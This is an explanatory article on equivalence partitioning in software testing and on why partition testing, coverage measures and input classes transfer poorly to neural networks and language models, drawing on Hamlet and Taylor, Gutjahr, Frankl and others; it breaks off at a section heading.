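# Input-space partitioning and why it breaks down for neural networks

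## What does equivalence partitioning assume?

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether the outputs are right. A program's input domain is the set of all inputs it could receive, which for nearly every useful program is too large to test in full. SWEBOK's *Software Testing*, a chapter in a reference guide for software engineers, treats a complete set of tests as infinite for practical purposes, so testers have to select inputs. Equivalence partitioning is one of the most common ways to do this. The tester divides the input domain into classes whose members the program should handle alike, runs one or a few inputs from each class, and assumes the results hold for the rest of the class. Kaner's *Teaching Domain Testing* lists several other names for the method, including domain testing and category partitioning. Older papers call the classes "subdomains".

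Equivalence partitioning was developed for programs that people wrote line by line. Developers now also have to test neural networks, whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training on examples rather than from written rules. A developer who tries a few hundred prompts on a language model before releasing it to millions of users assumes, like the tester of a payroll program, that untested inputs will give similar results to the tested ones.

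### Four tests for a billion triangles

Textbooks often teach the method with a small program that reads three side lengths and names the type of triangle. If the sides are whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, the input domain holds a billion triples. The specification, or description of what the program should do, allows four answers, which suggest four classes: invalid, equilateral, isosceles and scalene. A triple is invalid if the longest side is at least as long as the other two together, because the sides then cannot form a triangle. Every other triple is equilateral if all three sides match, isosceles if exactly two match, and scalene if none do.

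| Class | Condition | Inputs in the class | Test | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | sides cannot close | 499,999,500 | 2, 3, 9 | "invalid" |
| Equilateral | all three sides equal | 1,000 | 5, 5, 5 | "equilateral" |
| Isosceles | exactly two sides equal | 2,247,000 | 5, 5, 8 | "isosceles" |
| Scalene | all sides different | 497,752,500 | 4, 5, 6 | "scalene" |

The tester runs the program four times. If all four answers are right, the tester concludes that the program classifies triangles correctly, using the single run on 4, 5, 6 as evidence for almost half a billion other inputs.

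To recognise an isosceles triangle, the program should compare all three pairs of sides. Now suppose the programmer forgot to compare the first side with the third. The test on 5, 5, 8 still passes, but the program prints "scalene" for 5, 8, 5 and every other triangle in which only the first and third sides match. These 749,000 inputs are a third of the isosceles class, and the four tests miss all of them. The specification puts 5, 5, 8 and 5, 8, 5 in the same class, so a tester who sees only the specification cannot tell that the faulty program treats them differently.

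Experts disagree on how many classes even this toy program needs. Kaner reports published answers ranging from 4 tests to 140. Much of the spread comes from concerns unrelated to the size of the numbers, such as that a user might type a letter, enter only two sides, or wait so long between entries that the program times out. Each concern divides the inputs differently. For example, the sides 2, 2, 3 typed with and without a leading space belong in the same class if the concern is arithmetic, but in different classes if the concern is how the program reads text. Kaner therefore defines two tests as equivalent relative to a potential error if both could trigger it or neither could. He adds that testers with different experience will imagine different errors and so draw different classes.

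### The assumption and its names

In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) call a class homogeneous if the program succeeds on every input in it or fails on every input in it. One passed test then shows that the program succeeds on the whole class. Without homogeneity, a passed test strictly proves only that the program succeeds on that one input. The isosceles class above was not homogeneous. Splitting it into three, according to which two sides match, would have fixed the problem for this particular slip but would have required two more tests. As Hamlet and Taylor observe, some finer division would always have separated the successes from the failures, which is easy to see once somebody has found the failure.

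The idea behind equivalence partitioning is older than the term. In 1972 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) replied in *Toward a theory of test data selection* with a theorem that properly structured tests can demonstrate that a program has no errors. The theorem requires the rule for choosing tests to meet two conditions, which Zhu, Hall and May (1997) restate in their survey *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*. A rule is "reliable" if the program passes either all of the test sets the rule permits or none of them. It is "valid" if, for every error in the program, some permitted test set exposes it. When a rule meets both conditions, passing one permitted test set proves that the program has no errors, because any error would make the program fail some permitted set, by validity,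 and therefore every permitted set, by reliability.

For a rule such as "take any one input from each class", reliability means that the choice of representative makes no difference. Hamlet and Taylor renamed this property homogeneity. Reliability is of little use alone, because a rule that never picks an input on which the program fails is perfectly reliable, since every test set it permits will pass. According to Zhu and colleagues, researchers soon recognised that no computable rule satisfies both conditions for programs in general, and turned to approximations. Weyuker and Ostrand (1980), in *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains*, applied the property to individual classes and called a homogeneous class "revealing".

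A later name, the uniformity hypothesis, is franker about the logic. Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1991), in *Software Testing based on Formal Specifications*, wrote it as a formula. If φ(v) is the statement that the program behaves correctly for the value v, the hypothesis is

φ(v₀) ⇒ φ(v) for all v,

where v₀ is whichever value the tester happened to try. They concede that this is a strong hypothesis and may look unreasonable at first glance, and defend it as an open statement of what testers often assume anyway. In their scheme no test result means anything without its hypotheses. The tests and the hypotheses together imply that the program is correct, and the stronger the hypotheses, the fewer the tests. At one extreme the tester assumes nothing about how inputs resemble each other and must try them all. At the other the tester assumes that the program is correct and needs no tests.

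Bernot and colleagues also show how the hypothesis fails when applied to too broad a class. Under one rule in their example specification, a number inserted into a list goes in front if it is no larger than the list's first number. A tester who assumes uniformity over all numbers may pick 2 as the new number and 0 as the first. Since 2 is larger than 0, the rule does not apply, and the test passes without checking anything. To avoid this, they assume uniformity only within narrower classes, in this case the pairs of numbers to which the rule applies.

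Engineers still test this way. In *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024) illustrate the hypothesis with a car's braking system. The tester splits speed into ranges, such as 30 to 80 km/h, and a test at 35 km/h should then have the same result as a test at 72 km/h.

### Why ordinary code makes it plausible

A conventional program is a list of instructions with branching points, where a condition determines which instructions run next. An input's path is the sequence of instructions that run for it. Two inputs that satisfy the same conditions follow the same path, which is the main reason to expect the program to handle both correctly or both incorrectly.

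Zhu and colleagues use the example of a program that prices orders for two goods, X at £5 and Y at £10. Orders above £200 earn a 5% discount and orders above £1,000 earn 20%. A buyer of more than thirty Xs gets a further 10% off. There are two possibilities for the number of Xs and three for the total, so the code has six paths. Every order with at most thirty Xs and a total of at most £200 takes the same path, on which the price is 5x + 10y. If the programmer had typed 100 instead of 10, every order on that path with at least one Y would be priced wrongly, so almost any test of that path would catch the mistake.

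Mistakes in the conditions are harder to catch. Suppose the programmer gave the 5% discount to orders of £200 or more, when the specification says more than £200. An order of twenty Xs and ten Ys should cost £200, but the program charges £190. The specification puts this order in a class of 411 (counting the empty order), and only the 16 that total exactly £200 fail, so a tester who picks one order at random from the class has about a 4% chance of finding the fault. Testers therefore add inputs on and just beside the borders between classes, which is called boundary value analysis.

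Homogeneity is often false for ordinary code too, and Goodenough and Gerhart already warned that testing every path is not usually enough. But ordinary code provides a reason for the assumption and some guidance about where it tends to break, because testers can read the conditions in the code and check inputs near the boundaries those conditions define.

### Weighing inputs by how often they occur

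Counting failing inputs does not tell anyone how often a program will fail. That depends on the operational distribution, the frequencies with which inputs occur in actual use. The failure rate is the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution leads to a failure. If p(x) is the probability that input x occurs, and f(x) is 1 when the program fails on x and 0 when it succeeds, then

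failure rate = Σ p(x) f(x),

with the sum running over the whole input domain.

If all billion triples are equally likely, the triangle program with the missing comparison has a failure rate of 0.0749%, or about one run in 1,335. If pupils use the same program for homework in which six triangles in ten are isosceles, with the matching sides equally often in each position, the failure rate is 20%.

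Hamlet and Taylor conclude from this that a tester looking for failures should choose peculiar inputs, because those are likely to cause them. A tester who wants to know how the program will perform in daily use needs inputs that resemble daily use, which may seldom cause a failure. A test set built for one of these purposes is usually poor evidence for the other.

### From programs to language models

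So far each input has had one fixed result, but language models work differently. Given a prompt, a language model computes the probability that each token in its fixed vocabulary comes next. A token is a word or piece of a word. The surrounding software usually draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A prompt therefore determines a probability distribution over outputs rather than a single output, so the same prompt can produce a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next.

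Wiesbrock and Großmann adapt the uniformity hypothesis to trained systems such as object detectors and leave generative systems for later work, but the definitions carry over fairly easily. Let f(x) now be the failure probability of prompt x, the share of the model's sampled outputs to that prompt that count as failures. If 3 of 1,000 sampled answers to a medical question recommend a dangerous dose, the estimate of f(x) is 0.3%. The formula for the failure rate stays the same. A class is homogeneous if all its prompts have nearly the same failure probability. The older definition is the special case in which f(x) can only be 0 or 1.

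"Nearly the same" needs a numerical threshold. Failure probabilities of 0.01% and 1% differ by less than one percentage point, but over a million answers they mean about 100 failures and 10,000 failures. For rare and serious failures, it is probably better to compare probabilities by their ratio than by their difference.

A pass in a homogeneous class is also weaker evidence than it was for the triangle program, where one pass proved the program correct for the whole class. If every prompt in a class has a failure probability of exactly 1%, the class is perfectly homogeneous, but a single run will still pass 99% of the time, and 100 runs in a row will all pass about 37% of the time. One pass is therefore only weak evidence about the failure probability.

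Then there is the size of the domain. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts of exactly 100 tokens is

100,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰.

Most of these prompts are gibberish, but if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰ prompts, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A computer could quickly run the triangle program on every possible input, so partitioning is convenient there but not necessary. Dividing the 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts into a million classes still leaves an average of 10⁴⁹⁴ in each. A tester can try almost none of them, so any claim about the others depends on an assumption about how untested prompts relate to tested ones.

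### What a tester may want to claim

Equivalence partitioning was designed to support the claim that no input in a given class fails, so that f(x) = 0 for every x in the class. For a conventional program, this claim follows from one passed test if the class is homogeneous, meaning that its inputs either all pass or all fail. If the class is not homogeneous, a single failing input makes the claim false, however many others have passed.

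Testers can support a more modest claim, that failures are rarer than some rate, say one in 10,000, without assuming homogeneity, if they test enough inputs drawn at random from the operational distribution. Hamlet and Taylor found that partition tests as usually practised add little to this kind of confidence. The claim holds only for the distribution sampled, so it no longer applies if usage shifts or if somebody deliberately searches for failing inputs, as the makers of adversarial examples do when they alter an input slightly to make a model err.

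Often, though, a tester needs to know whether a system will handle one particular untested input correctly, such as a patient's question or an instruction to an agent with access to a bank account. A low failure rate does not show that it will. The faulty triangle program gets more than 99.9% of all triples right, but it gets 5, 8, 5 wrong every time. To infer from the tested inputs that a particular untested one will succeed, the tester has to show that they all belong to a class whose members behave alike. This again requires homogeneity, at least between the tested inputs and the one in question.

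## How much did a few passed tests prove for ordinary software?

If every class in a partition were homogeneous, one passed test per class would prove a program correct. Hamlet and Taylor showed that such classes exist for every program but that testers cannot use them. They also measured the imperfect classes that testers do use, and found that these improve surprisingly little on random testing.

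### Perfect classes

To build perfect classes, sort the inputs twice, once by the output that the specification requires and once by the output that the program gives. Two inputs belong to the same class if they agree on both. (Inputs for which the program gives no output at all form a group of their own.) For the triangle program that forgets to compare the first side with the third, the classes have these sizes:

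| Right answer | Program prints "invalid" | Prints "equilateral" | Prints "isosceles" | Prints "scalene" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 499,999,500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equilateral | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Isosceles | 0 | 0 | 1,498,000 | 749,000 |
| Scalene | 0 | 0 | 0 | 497,752,500 |

The program is right on every input in the diagonal cells and wrong on every input in the other cells, so every class is homogeneous. Hamlet and Taylor proved that if a tester runs one input from each nonempty class in this partition, all the tests pass if and only if the program is correct.

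One direction is obvious, since a correct program passes every test. For the other, write S(x) for the output that the specification requires on input x, and P(x) for the output that the program gives. Suppose all the tests pass. Then every cell off the diagonal must be empty, because otherwise the tester would have run an input from it and seen a failure. Any input x therefore lies in a diagonal cell, and the tester ran some input t from the same cell. The two inputs have the same required output and the same actual output, and t passed, so

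P(x) = P(t) = S(t) = S(x),

and the program is right on x as well.

Running one input from each non-empty class is difficult because the tester does not know which classes those are. A passed test on 5, 5, 8 shows nothing about the neighbouring cell, where the program prints "scalene" for an isosceles triangle. The tester would have to know about the missing comparison already to choose an input from that cell on purpose, and would have to prove from the code that the program never makes this mistake to be sure the cell is empty. A tester with such a proof for every cell off the diagonal knows that the program is correct and does not need to run the tests.

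In practice, testers work with classes that may contain both inputs the program handles correctly and inputs it fails on. Running several tests in each class improves their chances of finding a failure but doesn't guarantee it.

### The comparison with random testing

Random testing means drawing inputs from the whole input domain without regard to classes. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, trace the debate about it to two books from the late 1970s. One called random testing "probably the poorest" way to choose tests, and the other recommended it for the final testing of a program. In 1984, Duran and Ntafos ran simulations to settle the matter, and Hamlet and Taylor built on their work.

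Both studies compared the chance of finding at least one failure. If a program has failure rate θ, a random test passes with probability 1 − θ, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. Random testing therefore finds a failure with probability

1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ.

For partition testing, let θᵢ be the failure rate within class i and nᵢ the number of tests that the tester draws from it. The probability of finding a failure is then

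1 − ∏(1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ,

where the product runs over all the classes. For a fair comparison, the nᵢ add up to n.

Hamlet and Taylor began with a case that favours partition testing. A random input is equally likely to fall in any class, the tester runs one test per class, and all the failures lie in a single class. With 1,000 classes and a failure rate of 0.001, every input in that class fails, so partition testing is certain to find a failure. A thousand random tests can all miss the class, so they find a failure with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.63. Random testing is thus 0.63 times as effective, which is about the worst it can do in this model.

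With only 50 classes and the same failure rate θ, 5% of the inputs in the bad class fail. Partition testing finds a failure with probability 0.05 and random testing with probability 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 0.049. Random testing is now 98% as effective as partition testing, and both methods miss the fault about 95% of the time. Partition testing has a clear advantage only if the number of classes is of the same order as 1/θ. For a program that fails once in 100,000 runs, that means about 100,000 classes.

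Duran and Ntafos had used a more realistic model, in which the classes varied in size. Each class had a 2% chance of failing on more than 98% of its inputs, and otherwise failed on less than 4.9% of them. Partition testing did only slightly better than random testing. In one case, 32 random tests did as well as one test in each of 25 classes. Random testing needed 28% more tests in that case, but avoided the work of defining the classes. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* later extended this argument about effort to an ideal method that tests every homogeneous class exactly once. Even this method becomes less efficient than random testing if choosing each test takes too long.

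When Hamlet and Taylor varied the number of classes, the failure rates and the number of tests per class, random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing. For example, when each of 25 classes had a 10% chance of being bad, partition testing found a failure 93% of the time and random testing 85%.

They did not entirely trust this result. The simulated programs failed on about 4% of inputs, far more than released software should. The model also treated a class's failure rate as independent of how often random inputs landed in it, but testers often define a class because they suspect that something rare will go wrong there.

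### Where the advantage comes from

Hamlet and Taylor therefore changed the model so that random inputs were less likely to fall in classes with high failure rates. Random testing was then as little as 0.77 times as effective as partition testing. In another experiment, 24 of the 25 classes were "hidden", meaning that random inputs seldom reached them. For programs with low overall failure rates, partition testing was clearly better if each hidden class had at least a 1% chance of failing on all its inputs. When that chance was 0.1%, random testing was significantly better, presumably because partition testing spent nearly all its tests on classes that contained no failures.

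Homogeneity mattered much less than Hamlet and Taylor expected. In one version of the experiment, the failure rates of the bad classes ranged from 90% to 100%, and in another from 20% to 100%. The less homogeneous classes reduced the effectiveness of partition testing by at most 22%. Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partition testing's advantage comes only from testing more heavily where failures are likely. A few classes with failure rates far above the average are more useful for finding failures than many nearly homogeneous classes with ordinary rates.

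The triangle program shows how large the effect can be. Suppose all triples are equally likely and the tester picks one at random from each of the four classes. The missing comparison affects a third of the isosceles class, so the tester has a 33% chance of finding it. Four tests drawn at random from the whole domain have a 0.3% chance, and matching 33% would take about 540. Partitioning does better here, even though the isosceles class is far from homogeneous, because that class receives a quarter of the tests while holding only 0.2% of the inputs, and the fault happens to be in it.

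Using the same four classes can also make testing less effective. Suppose the program instead gives the wrong answer for a million scalene triples. Four random tests find this fault 0.4% of the time, but one test per class finds it only 0.2% of the time. Nearly half of all triples are scalene, so about two of the four random tests would be scalene, while partition testing includes only one.

Hamlet and Taylor therefore proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates on the parts of a program most likely to be faulty. Examples are code by the project's least experienced programmer, code that has failed before, code changed late, and code its author is uneasy about. A specification contains none of this information. Hamlet and Taylor considered partitions based only on the specification among the least valuable for exposing failures, although practitioners trusted them most.

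### Dividing the tests among the classes

A tester who does not know where the failures are can still ensure that partition testing is at least as good as random testing at finding them. Weyuker and Jeng showed in *Analyzing partition testing strategies* (1991) that this holds if all the classes are the same size and receive the same number of tests. Chen and Yu extended the result in 1994 to classes of any size, provided that the number of tests in each class is proportional to the number of inputs in it.

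The proof rests on a familiar inequality. Let wᵢ be the share of all inputs that lie in class i, and give the class the same share of the n tests. The overall failure rate is then θ = Σ wᵢθᵢ, and the probability that all the tests pass is

[∏(1 − θᵢ)^wᵢ]ⁿ.

The expression in brackets is a weighted geometric mean of the classes' pass rates, and 1 − θ is their weighted arithmetic mean. A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, so the tests are no more likely than n random tests to miss every failure.

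Chen and colleagues explain that no other way of dividing the tests guarantees this for every program. Any other division gives some class less than its share, and random testing can do better if the failures are in that class, as happened with the scalene triples.

Exact proportionality can be impractical. The equilateral class holds one triple in a million, and the smallest exactly proportional test set for the triangle program has two million tests. Critics objected to this, and Chen and colleagues answered that testers should approximate. Their procedure starts with one test in every class and gives each further test to the class with the fewest tests for its size. With 100 tests for the triangle program, it assigns one each to the equilateral and isosceles classes and 49 each to the other two. The chance of finding the missing comparison is still 33%, against 7.2% for 100 random tests.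 The chance of finding any of the million faulty scalene triples is 9.4%, against 9.5% for random tests.

Chen and colleagues report experiments comparing partition testing with random testing on published programs with deliberately inserted errors. The tester divided the input domain into equal classes and ran one test in each. The improvement over random testing ranged from statistically insignificant to 27% and averaged about 7.5%.

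Gutjahr's *Partition testing vs. random testing* (1999) made a stronger case for partition testing. Earlier comparisons had treated the failure rate of each class as known. Testers do not know these rates in advance, so Gutjahr treated them as random variables and showed that the older approach systematically favours random testing. If the rates are independent and have the same expected value, partition testing can be up to k times as likely as random testing to find a failure, where k is the number of classes.

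A simple case shows where the factor k comes from. Suppose one of ten classes contains nearly all the inputs, and each class independently has a 1% chance of failing on every input and otherwise works perfectly. Ten random tests will nearly all fall in the large class, so they find a failure only about 1% of the time. One test per class finds a failure if any of the ten classes is bad, which happens 9.6% of the time. Now suppose instead that every class fails on exactly 1% of its inputs. The expected failure rates are the same, but both methods now find a failure 9.6% of the time.

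So homogeneity can matter a great deal when the classes differ greatly in size and a small class is as likely to be faulty as a large one. The second condition has to be checked empirically for a given program, because it can't be derived from any of these models. In the example, almost all the additional failures that partition testing finds are in classes that hardly any inputs reach. If inputs occur with the same frequencies in actual use, fixing those failures will make little difference to most users.

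### Finding failures and gaining confidence

Hamlet and Taylor still called partition testing essential and listed several uses for it. Drawing up classes from the specification helps a team check its plans early, and is particularly good at revealing cases the programmer forgot to handle. A class in which nearly every input fails helps the programmer locate the fault. They also considered partition testing the only way to look for catastrophic failures so rare that they might otherwise appear only in use, when it is too late. In all these uses, the tester looks for failures in order to fix them.

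It is less clear how much the fixes improve the program. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, compared methods by the failure rate that remains after the programmer has fixed every failure found. They called the hunt for failures debug testing, and testing on inputs drawn from the operational distribution operational testing. Their model divides a program's failing inputs into failure regions, each of which a single fix removes. If region i contributes qᵢ to the failure rate in use, and each test has probability dᵢ of hitting it, the expected failure rate after T tests and the resulting fixes is

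Σ qᵢ(1 − dᵢ)ᵀ.

In operational testing dᵢ equals qᵢ, so the regions that cause the most failures in use are also the easiest to find. A debug tester may be likely to hit many regions that hardly matter and unlikely to hit the one that does. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare", in which the tester keeps finding failures but the program barely improves.

In one worked example, a program has one large failure region that adds 0.01 to the failure rate and five small ones that add 0.001 each. The developer wants to bring the total from 0.015 down to 0.01 or less, which requires removing either the large region or all five small ones. Each region lies in a separate input class, and the tester can run six tests. A test in the large region's class has a 1% chance of hitting that region. The results depend on how well the debug tester can target the small regions.

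| Choice of the six tests | Chance of finding any failure | Chance of reaching the target |
|---|---|---|
| Operational testing | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| One per class, always hitting the small regions | 100% | 100% |
| One per class, hitting each small region 70% of the time | 99.8% | 17.6% |
| One per class, hitting each small region 50% of the time | 96.9% | 4.1% |

The debug tester in the last row is 500 times as likely as an operational tester to hit a given small region with the test aimed at it, and almost always finds something to fix. But the program is less likely to reach the target than after operational testing, because only one of the debug tester's six tests can hit the large region, while all six operational tests can. On average, the debug tester still leaves a slightly lower failure rate, 0.0124 against 0.0144. Frankl and colleagues admit that the example is somewhat contrived,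 but it shows that the chance of finding a failure, which all the earlier comparisons used, can be a poor guide to how reliable the program will be.

Before releasing a program, a developer typically runs the tests until no more failures appear and takes this as evidence that the program will work. Many of those tests once exposed faults that the programmer has since fixed, and Hamlet and Taylor saw no reason to think that such tests mean anything further once the faults are gone. Frankl and colleagues write that, for safety-critical software, debug testing may well remove failures too rare for operational testing to find, but it cannot demonstrate how reliable the program has become.

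Hamlet and Taylor also considered a more demanding goal, which was confidence that no class contains a hidden failure. Dividing the domain can make this goal harder to reach. With 20 classes, keeping the overall chance of a hidden failure to 1 in 1,000 means keeping it to about 1 in 20,000 in every class. In their model of this goal, partition testing needed many times more tests than random testing unless the tester accepted very low confidence. They considered this model more questionable than their main one, but the need for a stricter limit in each class does not depend on it.

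The usual number of tests is far too small even for the more modest goal of showing a low failure rate in use. To be 99% confident that a program fails less than once in a million runs, a tester needs about 4.6 million passed tests drawn from the operational distribution. If testing one input from each of 100 classes is about as good as random testing, passing all 100 tests gives high confidence only that the program fails less than about once in 25 runs. Hamlet and Taylor think no clever choice of classes makes up for a difference that large.

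## Why is it hard to define input classes for a neural network?

Testers take their input classes from the specification, as with the four classes of triangle, or from the code, as with the six paths of the pricing program. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) found in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that neither source works well for trained systems. They wrote this white paper with engineers from Airbus, Renault, the French railways and other companies that have to show their products are safe.

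### Specifications without pixels

The pricing specification defines its classes in the same terms as the inputs. Orders above £200 earn a discount, so a tester can compute any order's total and pick orders on either side of that threshold. A specification for a car's camera software might instead require it to detect pedestrians. At 640 by 480 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, each image is a list of 921,600 numbers, and nobody knows a rule about those numbers that separates images with a pedestrian from images without one. Developers use a neural network for this task largely because they can't write such a rule.

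A tester can still tell whether a picture shows a pedestrian, but judging pictures one at a time doesn't reveal where the class ends, so testers can't pick inputs at its edge as boundary value analysis requires. Testers can also describe narrower classes in words, such as pedestrians at night in the rain, but the network's mistakes may not follow those divisions.

Another idea is to put similar images in the same class, which requires a measure of similarity. A common choice is Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between two lists of numbers. Suppose somebody brightens an image by 10 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. All 921,600 numbers change by 10, so the distance from the original is

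10 × √921,600 = 9,600.

Suppose somebody instead paints out a distant pedestrian who fills 1,000 pixels, changing 3,000 numbers by 100 each. The distance is then

100 × √3,000 ≈ 5,477.

By this measure, the picture without the pedestrian is closer to the original than the brightened picture is. Delseny and colleagues conclude that such distances do not capture how similar two images are, and they list finding an acceptable measure as an open problem.

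Language models have the same difficulty. "Answer helpfully" contains no condition that a tester could check token by token. A question about how much paracetamol to give a 3-year-old needs a different answer if one added character changes the age to 30, but the same answer if the whole question is reworded.

The specification also leaves open which answers count as helpful. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (Marijan and Gotlieb, 2022) describes this as a missing test oracle, meaning the tester has no expected output to compare with the actual one. Testers sometimes give the same input to several systems and treat disagreement as a sign of error, but all the systems can make the same mistake. Hamlet and Taylor's perfect classes depend on knowing both the required and the actual output for every input. A computer can work out both for a billion triangles. For photographs, a person usually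 has to supply the required output, and for open-ended questions two people may disagree about it.

### One path for nearly every input

A neural network's program mostly multiplies and adds, combining the input with a large set of learned numbers called parameters. Nearly every input goes through the same instructions in the same order, and a language model repeats them for each token it produces. Some models are a partial exception because they send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. But they learn this routing during training, so it may not match any distinction in the specification.

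Testers often measure how thorough their tests are by coverage, the share of some set of items that the tests exercise. Statement coverage, for example, is the share of a program's instructions that the tests run at least once. In the pricing program, testing one small order leaves the discount instructions unused. In a neural network, a single image may run almost all the code, whether or not the network recognises what is in it. Delseny and colleagues therefore think that covering instructions, decisions or paths reveals little about whether a network behaves correctly. They also reject covering each parameter, because the network's behaviour depends on all the parameters together.

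They do consider conventional tests useful for checking a network's components, for instance to make sure that a calculation never exceeds the largest number the computer can store. Such tests can show that the software carries out the network's arithmetic correctly, but the network can still miss a pedestrian when its arithmetic is correct.

### Regions instead of paths

Many networks contain something that resembles branching. A network consists of layers of units, also called neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights and adds up the results and a learned constant. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs this sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Each ReLU is therefore either on or off for a given input, and the pattern of on and off units is roughly analogous to a path through a program.

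Consider a machine with two thermometers that should raise an alarm when their readings, a and b, differ by more than 2 degrees. A network can do this with two units:

h₁ = ReLU(a − b) and h₂ = ReLU(b − a).

Their sum is the absolute difference between the readings. The network should raise the alarm when the sum exceeds 2, but suppose training has set the limit at 3.

When a is higher, only the first unit is on, and the network's score is a − b. When b is higher, only the second unit is on, and the score is b − a. Each of these two sets of inputs is a linear region, which means that the same units are on for every input in the set and the network computes one linear formula.

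| Readings | Unit that is on | Score | Network's output | Right output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 15 | first | 5 | alarm | alarm |
| 20 and 17.5 | first | 2.5 | no alarm | alarm |
| 20 and 19 | first | 1 | no alarm | no alarm |
| 15 and 20 | second | 5 | alarm | alarm |

The first three inputs lie in the same region, but the network is wrong about the second. In the pricing program, the formula on each path computed the answer directly, so one wrong coefficient made the answer wrong for almost every order on that path. This network compares the result of its formula with a limit, and inputs in the same region can fall on either side of that limit. A tester could split each region at the limit to get classes in which the network always gives the same output. Whether that output is right depends on the correct limit, which can only come from the specification. The thermometer specification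 states the limit, but a request to detect pedestrians does not.

Larger networks also have far too many regions to test one by one. A network with n units has up to 2ⁿ patterns of on and off, or about 10¹⁵⁰ for a small network of 500 units. Many of these patterns never occur, but a tester can't easily list the ones that do. Looking at one layer alone doesn't solve this. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of a small network where the inputs (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.5) turn on the same units in the first hidden layer but different units in the next.

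For language models, even the comparison with regions is only approximate. Nearly all of them are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compute from the input how much each token influences the others. Their output is therefore not a linear formula of the input, even across inputs that turn on the same ReLUs.

### Counting active neurons

Researchers turned to a simpler measure that counts neurons one at a time. DeepXplore, a testing tool from 2017, introduced neuron coverage. The tester runs the test inputs, records every neuron's output, and scales the outputs within each layer to lie between 0 and 1. A neuron counts as covered if its scaled output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. Then

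neuron coverage = number of covered neurons ÷ number of all neurons.

*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses a network of six neurons to show how coverage depends on the chosen threshold. For one input, four neurons exceed a threshold of 0, so coverage is 67%. With a threshold of 0.75, only one neuron counts and coverage drops to 17%.

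High coverage can be easy to reach. In the thermometer network, the readings 20 and 15 turn on the first unit, and the readings 15 and 20 turn on the second. Both tests pass and together they cover both units, but the network still misses every difference above 2 and up to 3 degrees. Sun and colleagues note that a few inputs from the training data can bring a real network to 100% coverage. According to Marijan and Gotlieb, a network tested this way may still fail on trivial adversarial examples.

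Sun and colleagues proposed stricter measures, modelled on a rule for testing aircraft software. That rule requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. In one version for networks, the tester must find two inputs for which only one neuron in a layer switches on or off, and a neuron in the next layer switches too. This tests how neurons affect each other, but it still doesn't define a class of inputs on which the network is equally right or wrong.

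Harel-Canada and colleagues asked whether raising neuron coverage improves tests. They took two standard algorithms for creating adversarial examples and added a term that rewards more varied neuron activity. They used the modified algorithms to produce 2,095 test suites, containing over 200,000 images, for eight networks that recognise handwritten digits, classify small photographs or steer a car. They counted an altered image as a defect if it made the network err. The table shows how coverage was related to three desirable properties, with 64 results for each.

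| Property of the test suite | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Finds defects | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Contains natural-looking images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Leads to a balanced range of outputs | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Higher coverage often went with fewer defects found and stranger images. Harel-Canada and colleagues stress that these are correlations and do not call the measure useless, but they warn against generating tests to maximize it. Their method may explain part of the decline in defects, because an algorithm that must also vary neuron activations can be less effective at fooling the network.

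### Neuron coverage in language models

Most early work on coverage concerned images. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coverage measures on transformer language models with about 110 million to 7 billion parameters, small by 2026 standards. The tasks included classifying news articles, judging whether two questions mean the same thing, translating and summarising.

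The classification experiments used 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly, along with two altered copies of each. One copy had a change that didn't affect the model's answer, such as "Htow" for "How", and the other had a change that made the model err, such as "medicwne" for "medicine". If failing inputs activated neurons that other inputs leave inactive, the copies that caused errors should have added much more coverage than the copies that didn't. Across the measures and models, they added only about 0.32% more.

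One coverage measure counts neurons whose output falls outside the range seen on the training data. For models that, like most chatbots, generate text one token at a time, the harmless copies raised this measure by 21.6 percentage points and the erroneous copies by 22.1. The difference was statistically significant in 16 of 26 comparisons, but it was small. Coverage hardly distinguishes inputs the model gets wrong from those it gets right, so classes based on it would probably contain both. Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's output over all the tokens in a text, which may hide the effect of a single misspelt word, so a different way of reading the neurons might do better.

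Coverage usually reflected how varied a test suite was. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 different texts with sets made by lightly altering a much smaller sample. The coverage measures ranked these sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 cases on classification tasks and 18 of 22 on translation and summarising. They also gave higher scores, as expected, to sets with more than one category of text in 30 of 33 cases. A tester could use coverage to notice that a test suite contains many near-copies or lacks a whole category.

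Coverage also helped somewhat in the search for failures. Ren and colleagues generated 10,000 new texts by making random changes to 1,000 originals, and 1,589 of them caused errors. They then repeated the process but kept any changed text that increased coverage as a starting point for further changes. The number of errors rose only to 1,604 with plain neuron coverage, but to 2,045 with three measures combined, 29% more than without coverage. Like Hamlet and Taylor's suspicion testing, this method directs tests to places where failures are more likely, but it does not allow one passed test to stand for others.

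### Covering the requirements in a prompt

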